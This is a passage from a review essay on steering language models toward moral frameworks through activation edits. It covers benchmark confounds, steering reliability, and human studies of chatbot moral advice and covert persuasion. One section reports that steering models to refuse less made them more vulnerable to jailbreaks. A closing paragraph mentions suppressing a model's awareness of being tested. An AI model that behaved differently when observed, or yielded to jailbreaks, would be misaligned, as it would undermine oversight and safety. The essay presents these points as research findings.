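The part of the vector inside the space had only 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. Removing the letter part didn't leave a useful moral vector. On the scale of answer probabilities, the complete vector shifted the moral label by 0.018, and the vector without its letter part shifted it by 0.006.

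Vectors made without moral information also produced the letter effect. The average gradient for the relevant letters, scaled to the same length as the original vector, had nearly twice the original's effect. The plain difference between the two letters' output columns had 71% of the original's effect. So a direction made from output tokens alone can produce a large gain on a score read from those tokens. The naming score could have the same problem.

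When Gao and colleagues built the vector from activations recorded at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. The label effect was small with both vectors. At the middle layer of the four depths they tested, the moral label had a larger effect than the letter, but at later layers the letter had the larger effect.

On Social Chemistry 101, where the models judged actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors followed the moral label more than the letter under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues edited Llama, Mistral and Gemma near the middle of the network for this dataset but three quarters of the way through for NormBank, so the different result may come from the layer, the dataset or both. The problem isn't confined to moral questions. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors again followed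 the letter more on average, with Qwen as the exception.

Editing attention heads didn't avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues repeated the NormBank test with vectors added only to the heads whose probes worked best, as in *Inference-Time Intervention*. In the three models where this edit worked with the original letters, its effect stayed tied to those letters under every reassignment.

Building the vector under all six assignments and averaging the results partly corrects this, because no letter then always goes with the same label. Averaging reduced the advantage of the letter over the label in every model and reversed it in Llama and Gemma, although the letter kept a slight advantage in Mistral. The averaged vector produced a smaller gain with the original letters (1.26 instead of 4.62) but a larger one when the models answered with the label itself (3.91 instead of 2.85). Averaging did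 not help the models tell the contexts apart, because adding the same vector to a taboo context and an expected one pushes both toward "expected".

By this standard, Yuan and colleagues' test with A and B is better than it might seem, because their directions came from responses that named frameworks, not letters. It still lacks a run with the letters swapped. Yu and colleagues' vectors are also less likely to reflect a bias toward one letter, because they came from one-sentence scenes without answer options.

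### Multiple choice and free text

A multiple-choice score may also fail to predict what a model writes. Gao and colleagues applied the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for three behaviours to Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored the original A/B questions by the change in log-likelihood, and 918 free-text answers by the median rating of three language-model judges on a scale from 0 to 10. On 180 of these answers, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human readers who didn't know which answers came from a steered model.

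| Behaviour | Change on A/B questions | Change in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | +3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusing requests | +3.3 | −0.13 |
| Flattering the user | −0.5 | +1.11 |

The refusal vector would pass a multiple-choice test and fail in use, while the flattery vector would do the opposite. The two columns use different doses, so the mismatch may partly depend on dose. The averages also hide differences between the models. For example, nearly all of the increase in made-up content came from the larger model.

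None of these behaviours is moral reasoning. Most of the moral steering results are based on scores of the first kind, which record a name, a rating or a verdict. Xu and Sun instead graded free explanations, and in their main experiments the framework vectors had little specific effect.

### What the ETHICS questions measure

Yuan and colleagues chose their attention heads with probes trained on the ETHICS benchmark, as did Xu and colleagues for their study of moral scales. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that the benchmark's questions do not test whether a model follows the theories they are named after.

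Their main objection is philosophical. The deontology questions test whether a model can apply certain rules, but a utilitarian can accept those rules too. Rule utilitarianism selects the rules that have the best consequences when followed, so it may recommend keeping promises as firmly as Kant does. The theories differ in why a rule holds, which the questions don't test. The utilitarianism questions require the model to judge which situation is more pleasant. At most, this tests hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare. Many utilitarians reject hedonism, and a deontologist can judge pleasantness equally well.

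The labels are also unreliable. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three categories named after a moral theory. They disagreed with the existing label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, and judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology prompts could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible, so they tested no ethical reasoning. These are small samples with two labellers, so the percentages could be off by several points.

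Xu and colleagues' utilitarianism probe matched the crowdworkers' ETHICS labels 84% of the time in Llama-3.3-70B, while the two philosophers matched them 81% of the time. Since the probe agrees with the crowdworkers about as often as trained ethicists do, it has probably learned what crowdworkers find pleasant, which doesn't require a representation of utilitarian theory.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the heads they found with ETHICS also work well on a different dataset, AITA, and that they chose feed-forward units without using labels. This is a fair answer to the complaint about label quality, since noisy labels would make good heads harder to find but wouldn't produce a steering effect by themselves. It doesn't answer the philosophical objection, because "work well" means only that the model outputs the name of the requested framework.

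### Reliability from one input to the next

An average score can hide inputs on which steering fails or backfires. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that a vector's effect varied from input to input and that, for some concepts, spurious biases explained much of this variation. Vectors often worked on new prompts, but for several concepts a reasonable change of wording stopped them from working.

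They also concluded that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. The moral experiments don't fit this pattern well, because gating deontological units raised the utilitarian share in Llama and lowered it in Vicuna, even with the same ETHICS questions and dilemmas. A moral edit therefore needs to be tested in each model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for building vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. A vector that raised a score by 1 on 60% of inputs and lowered it by 0.5 on the other 40% would still have an average gain of 0.4.

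Steering has been found to work better when the training differences point in similar directions, because their average then represents each of them more closely. If n differences have length one and are at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/√n and a cosine of 1/√n with each of them. With 100 pairs, that is 0.1, so the average hardly represents any of the pairs. If all the differences point the same way, the cosine is 1.

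Vectors from the seven types of prompt also often pointed in different directions, and no type was clearly the best. Xu and Sun saw the same with moral vectors, which changed more with the position of the instruction than with the framework. On single inputs, the calibrated method looks better than the vectors that Braun and colleagues studied, since raising the weight rarely lowered a dilemma's score. But that score again measures the name. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun and colleagues set out to test moral reasoning.

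### Side effects on related behaviour

Most steering studies check for side effects with benchmarks of fluency, general knowledge or mathematics. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) argue that these benchmarks miss the behaviours most likely to change, those closely related to the target. They use "specificity" for whether an edit alters only the intended property, a broader sense than Xu and Sun's. They divide it into three parts: whether the edit preserves general abilities, whether it preserves related behaviour, and whether it still preserves that behaviour under unusual or hostile prompts.

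AxBench, a large steering benchmark from 2025, steers models toward concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge and requires them to include the concept even where it makes no sense. It has been criticised because, although this shows how strongly a method can push a model, the benchmark has no clear measure of what else should stay the same and doesn't test moral behaviour.

Goyal and Daumé's main experiment was about excessive refusal. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also turn down harmless ones, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The experiment used five methods to steer four models to refuse less, and included examples of harmful requests paired with refusals so that the vectors would preserve those refusals.

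Steered with the usual difference between averages, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 92% of the harmless requests, up from 84%. Its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.93, which was not a statistically significant change. When the harmful requests were preceded by a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards), the score fell from 0.55 without steering to 0.27 with it. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 0.05 to 0.30.

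This may be because, in Qwen, a jailbreak moved the activations of harmful requests toward the region where harmless ones lie, and the vector made the model more compliant in that region. Testing only requests without a jailbreak would have made the edit look safe. Similarly, steering models to rely more on information in the prompt also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant information.

Neither experiment involved moral judgment, but the same design would suit a moral edit. For a utilitarian setting, one could check whether the model still refuses to help with a fraud, and whether it still refuses when the user claims that the fraud will save lives. Yuan and colleagues tested general abilities and writing quality, and used a second dataset, DailyDilemmas, to show that the intended effect carries over to other dilemmas. They did not test whether the edit also changes related moral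 behaviour, or how the edited model responds to hostile prompts.

### Coherence and the choice of site

The usual benchmarks can miss even damage to the text itself. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate", and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. Strong steering made the answers incoherent, and smaller doses were enough when it pushed the model into an extreme persona than when it pushed the model back toward neutral. Even when the answers no longer made sense, scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except one that fabricates information. Instruction-following scores fell, but only at larger doses than those at which coherence collapsed.

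Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to edit, because it combines the outputs of all earlier layers and a vector taken from it picks up unrelated material. They looked for where the persona first enters the stream. In Qwen this was the attention output of layer 20 for most personas, and in Llama that of layer 14. They then scored each head i in that layer by

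s_i = c_i · c

where c_i is the head's contribution to the persona vector and c is the sum over all heads. These scores add up to ‖c‖², so each one gives the head's share of the total. Three heads in each model stood out across all six personas. Steering only these heads still controlled the persona, with much less loss of coherence than steering the stream.

This is good evidence that a narrower edit can do less damage, as Yuan and colleagues argue in favor of localization. It also counts against their calibrated method, which edits the whole stream at up to 25 layers. Their coherence ratings are more informative than a knowledge benchmark, but the rated responses have a fixed format and a one-sentence reason, so the text has little opportunity to become incoherent.

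It is less clear that a few heads could control a moral framework. The "evil" persona is the closest of the six to morality, but it is a way of behaving badly rather than a theory of right and wrong. Izawa and colleagues also found that their three heads mainly changed style and had little effect on factual content. A Kantian answer has to give different reasons from a utilitarian one, even in the same style.

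## What the control would mean for ethical behaviour

Even if the edits worked perfectly, so that a request for 0.3 utilitarian always produced a score of 0.3, a user would still need to know what that number meant and whether she or anyone else should control such a setting. Experiments on activations can't settle either question. The relevant evidence comes from arguments and from studies of people who took moral advice from chatbots.

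### Three meanings of a weight of 0.3

A weight of 0.3 on utilitarianism could mean that three answers in ten apply utilitarianism and seven apply deontology. It could mean that every answer blends the two, giving consequences about 30% of the weight. Or it could mean that the model assigns utilitarianism a 30% chance of being correct and takes that uncertainty into account when it decides.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) gave military cadets a war dilemma in which minimizing total deaths conflicts with protecting civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers saves all the civilians but leads to about 6 million deaths in total. Sacrificing all the civilians saves the soldiers and leads to about 4 million. The cadets could also choose one of three compromises, including an even split that leads to about 5 million deaths. The paper treats minimizing total deaths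 as the utilitarian choice and protecting civilians as the deontological one, though a strict Kantian might reject every option.

Ten people might each bring this dilemma to the adviser. If 0.3 means three answers in ten, the adviser tells three of them to sacrifice the civilians and seven to sacrifice the soldiers. If it means a blend, the adviser tells all ten to compromise. The option closest to 30% is to sacrifice most of the soldiers and save most of the civilians. But about 6 million people would also die under this option, so a utilitarian would consider it no better than protecting every civilian, and a deontologist would consider it worse.

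A credence gives no advice until the adviser has a rule for acting under uncertainty. One rule is to follow the likelier theory, which protects the civilians all ten times. Another is to weigh how much is at stake under each theory. Protecting the civilians costs 2 million extra lives by utilitarian standards. Let D be how bad deontology considers the sacrifice of all the civilians, measured in the same unit of millions of lives. The expected losses are then

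0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for protecting the civilians, and 0.7 × D for minimizing total deaths.

When D is below about 0.86, the adviser again minimizes total deaths all ten times. There is no agreed way to set D, and a deontologist who considers the prohibition absolute would make D infinite. Even a 1% credence in deontology would then be enough to make the adviser follow the prohibition.

| Meaning of 0.3 | Advice to ten people with this dilemma | Utilitarian share by names |
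|---|---|---|
| Three answers in ten | Three minimize deaths, seven protect civilians | 30% |
| A blend in each answer | All ten compromise | No score if the answers analyse both frameworks |
| A credence, following the likelier theory | All ten protect civilians | About 0% |
| A credence, weighing the stakes, with D = 0.5 | All ten minimize deaths | About 100% |

Yuan and colleagues' count of names therefore captures only the first meaning, and only across different dilemmas. A model that always writes its most likely token gives the same answer to everyone who presents the same dilemma.

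The test with the letters A and B comes closer to a credence, because Llama divided its probability between two moral principles. But an adviser that weighs the stakes should change its verdict when enough lives depend on it, whereas the target of the edit depends only on the requested weight. A simple check would be to hold the weight at 0.3 and vary the number of lives.

Users may well want a blend. Before they received any advice, 61% of the cadets chose one of the three compromises.

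The two weights also don't have to sum to 1. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured people's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately, with a method called process dissociation. It uses ten dilemmas in which a harmful act has the better overall outcome and ten in which it doesn't. The standard model assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. Otherwise, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D and accepts it the rest of the time. She then rejects the harm with probability

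U + (1 − U)D

when the outcomes also count against it, and (1 − U)D when they count in its favour. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

For example, someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where outcomes count against it, and in six of the ten where they favour it, has U = 0.3 and D ≈ 0.86. Someone who rejects it in five of the first ten cases and two of the second ten also has U = 0.3, but D is only about 0.29. The calibrated method would have to give both of them a deontological weight of 0.7. Testing an edited model on the same 20 dilemmas would show whether a more deontological setting makes it attend more to duties, less to outcomes, or both. This test would also score verdicts instead of names.

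### Moral competence and moral performance

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A competent adviser might judge a lie differently after learning that it protects a surprise party, but not after learning that today is Tuesday.

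*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Predicting their answers would not show that the system understood mathematics.

Standard test questions can hide the difference because they already pick out what matters. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues in 2025 that showed this. On published vignettes, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. On new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided moral vocabulary, several models did significantly worse than people. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows how much results can depend on how a test presents a case.

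Yuan and colleagues' test has the same weakness. The models read summaries of the Reddit posts, so the model that wrote the summaries had already picked out some of what matters. A response to such a summary is weak evidence of competence, whatever framework it names. The naming score doesn't test performance either, because it doesn't measure whether the verdict is appropriate by any standard.

Xu and Sun's rubric is closer to a test of competence within a framework, since it gives credit for applying the framework's standard to the facts. But a model could still reach its verdict in some other way and then write a good Kantian justification for it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also warn that existing evaluations may not adequately assess the moral reasoning that models need as advisers and agents.

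A better test would change the facts and see which changes affect the edited model's answers. Sauter and Schirmer's altered dilemmas would suit this well. For an act utilitarian, replacing a stranger with the adviser's own family should make no difference by itself, because everyone's welfare counts equally. Spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule should matter more to a utilitarian than to a deontologist. A higher utilitarian weight should therefore make a model respond more to benefits and less to family ties. If those responses stayed the same while the names changed, the edit would not have given the model a utilitarian's sensitivity to reasons.

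Sauter and Schirmer's comparison with people shows why agreement on verdicts isn't enough to tell whether a model's judgements shift as people's do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with their human survey on half of the original scenarios, but the correlation between its shifts and people's was only 0.09 when the dilemma involved someone close. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on 35% of the originals, yet its shifts had correlations with people's of 0.52 for explicit benefits and 0.61 for vivid suffering. These correlations are rough because the survey had only 20 scenarios.

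May does not think current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. If he is right, a steered model could at best imitate how someone who holds a moral theory would answer. That may be enough for a simulation, but it is a poor basis for deciding who gets an organ transplant, UAB Reporter's example of a decision that requires moral competence.

### What moral advice does to its readers

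Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, showed US residents a trolley dilemma and an answer ChatGPT had given to essentially the same question. In one version, pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop the trolley and save five people. Of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63% thought pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. Across the experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read, so they probably underestimated its influence.

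The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. People who ignored the advice may be more likely to forget it, so the advice's effect on all readers could be smaller.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers then tested whether the arguments made the difference. Some of the 1,269 participants read the full answer and others read only the recommendation. With ChatGPT as the adviser, and an argument included, approval of pushing the stranger was 70% when the advice favoured it and 27% when the advice opposed it. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. An edit that changes a model's reasons but not its verdict might therefore do little to change what a reader concludes about the case. The experiment used a single dilemma and answers from ChatGPT's first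 weeks, so it can't show what happens when a user hears the same kind of reason repeatedly.

Lyu and colleagues studied repeated exposure using two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one arguing from deontology and the other from utilitarianism. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, and a week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. The group with the deontological chatbot then scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group in deontological inclination, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

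Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the gap in deontological inclination had shrunk by about 40%. They take the lasting effect as a sign that people internalized the principles, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered the judgments they made after the discussion.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans rated 11 imaginary new policies after their discussions with the chatbots. The chatbots had not mentioned these policies, which covered subjects such as abortion, gun restrictions and the death penalty. In the analysis, the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological inclination, which lowered their intention to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a deontological outlook makes people wary of endorsing any change that might be wrong. Only the chatbots were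 randomly assigned, so another factor that affects both inclinations and policy views could explain part of the link between them.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested covert persuasion on 53 people. Their chatbot tried to lower the immorality ratings of participants who started above the middle of a nine-point scale and raise those of participants who started below it. In the larger group, which started above the middle, ratings of the targeted scenarios fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later, while ratings of scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

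Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, and the neutral comparison doesn't fully correct for this because it mixes high and low starting points. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing, but a person can like a chatbot even when she notices that it is trying to persuade her.

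Influence of this kind may be easy to reverse. Tossell and colleagues studied cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, in nearly equal proportions for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes could come from being asked repeatedly.

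None of these experiments used a model with edited activations. Readers see only the text, so an edit can influence them only as far as it changes the text. A chatbot that argues from one theory through 20 dilemmas is a stronger treatment than some of Xu and Sun's vectors, which changed only a few words of an explanation.

### Who should hold the setting

People who think carefully about ethics still disagree, and even a model without an adjustable setting favours some moral views over others. *Governing AI through character*, an article about the public texts of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that the company's own moral judgments often enter early, through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. An adjustable setting would let users with other views revise one of those choices.

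The same article warns of "moral compression", in which an institution reduces many moral languages and disagreements to a portable principle, label or score. A number between 0 and 1 is an extreme case, and it cannot represent the views of a user who rejects both theories or cares most about loyalty. Adding frameworks would help, and a softmax can take any number of scores, but Yuan and colleagues have tested only pairs of frameworks.

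Simulation avoids some of this difficulty, because a researcher may need only the average of many artificial respondents. But most of the cadets preferred a compromise to either extreme, so a simulated population of pure utilitarians and pure deontologists could match the human average and still misrepresent most people. A prompt works better than the edits for simulating committed adherents of one theory.

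Another argument for the setting is that an operator can log it, publish it and compare it across systems, which is harder with a long prompt. But the log would record only the request. When Yuan and colleagues gated Vicuna toward utilitarianism, it became more deontological, and a log would have recorded "utilitarian". An inspector would also need measurements from the same model on similar dilemmas.

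The setting also makes it easy to pick the theory that supports a decision already made. A manager who wants to break a promise to an employee could set the utilitarian weight to 1, get a fluent argument about the overall benefit, and pass it on as impartial advice. She could also do this with a prompt, but anyone who read the prompt would see what she had asked for. One safeguard would be to show answers from both settings side by side. This would require only one extra answer, and it fits the recommendation by Tossell and colleagues that moral AI should present competing values together and make trade-offs transparent.

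Operators could hide the setting from users, and an auditor who checked only the prompt and the stored weights would miss an activation edit. The usual remedy is to tell users about the influence, but the evidence that this protects them is discouraging. In the 2023 trolley experiment, ChatGPT's advice shifted approval of pushing the stranger by 38 percentage points when participants knew it came from ChatGPT, compared with 55 points when they thought it came from a moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues call the two effects almost the same. Disclosure may have helped somewhat, since the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance, but a large effect remained.

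That disclosure concerned who gave the advice, not which moral theory it applied. Telling users that an assistant gives consequences 80% of the weight might work better, because they would then know what its advice tends to leave out. Hidden system prompts and fine-tuning raise the same problem, so any disclosure rule should cover them too.

The hardest objection concerns who decides which principles a model should follow, a question Lyu and colleagues raise. Letting users decide is easiest to defend when the advice concerns their own lives, but most moral dilemmas involve other people, and even private decisions rarely affect only the user. A patient waiting for an organ has at least as much at stake as the doctor who consults the assistant, and has not agreed to the doctor's favourite moral theory. In a court, litigants with similar cases should face the same setting, so individual judges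 shouldn't choose it.

### From answers to actions

No edited model plays a game with other agents, spends money or carries out a task in the moral-steering experiments of Yuan and colleagues; Shi, Yu and colleagues; Sauter and Schirmer; and Xu and Sun. The human studies also measure only judgments and voting intentions. It is therefore unknown whether a model that gives deontological reasons under an edit would also keep a promise when breaking it would help finish a job.

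An edit that works on one-sentence answers could fail on a long task. The calibrated method changes every token the model generates, including those that form a command or a line of code, where the moral balance is irrelevant and an error could stop the task. An agent also reads its own earlier output, so a reason it wrote at the start could keep affecting its choices after the operator changes the setting.

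Mixing frameworks across the steps of a task can also make an agent fail by the standards of both. Suppose an agent lies to a supplier because the lie produces the best outcome, then confesses a few steps later because honesty is a duty. It has broken the duty and lost the benefit. A weight of 0.3 that worked well as an average over separate dilemmas could produce this behaviour in a single task.

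Researchers could test this by giving an edited agent tools and a case in which the two theories recommend different actions, then scoring its logged actions. The natural comparison would be an agent prompted to follow the same framework. The test should also include cases like the teacher's, where both theories forbid falsifying the evidence, to check that neither setting makes the agent more willing to falsify evidence.

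In deployed systems, only the developer of a closed model, or a company that hosts it, could apply these edits. Steering is useful in safety testing. Xu and Sun cite work by Hua and colleagues (2026) that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, in order to reveal how it would behave in deployment. This edit is meant to measure the model, not to give it a moral outlook. The laboratory results on moral steering do not show whether any developer has edited moral representations in a product, or whether such an edit would keep working in long conversations, with users who argue back, and alongside a commercial model's other safeguards.
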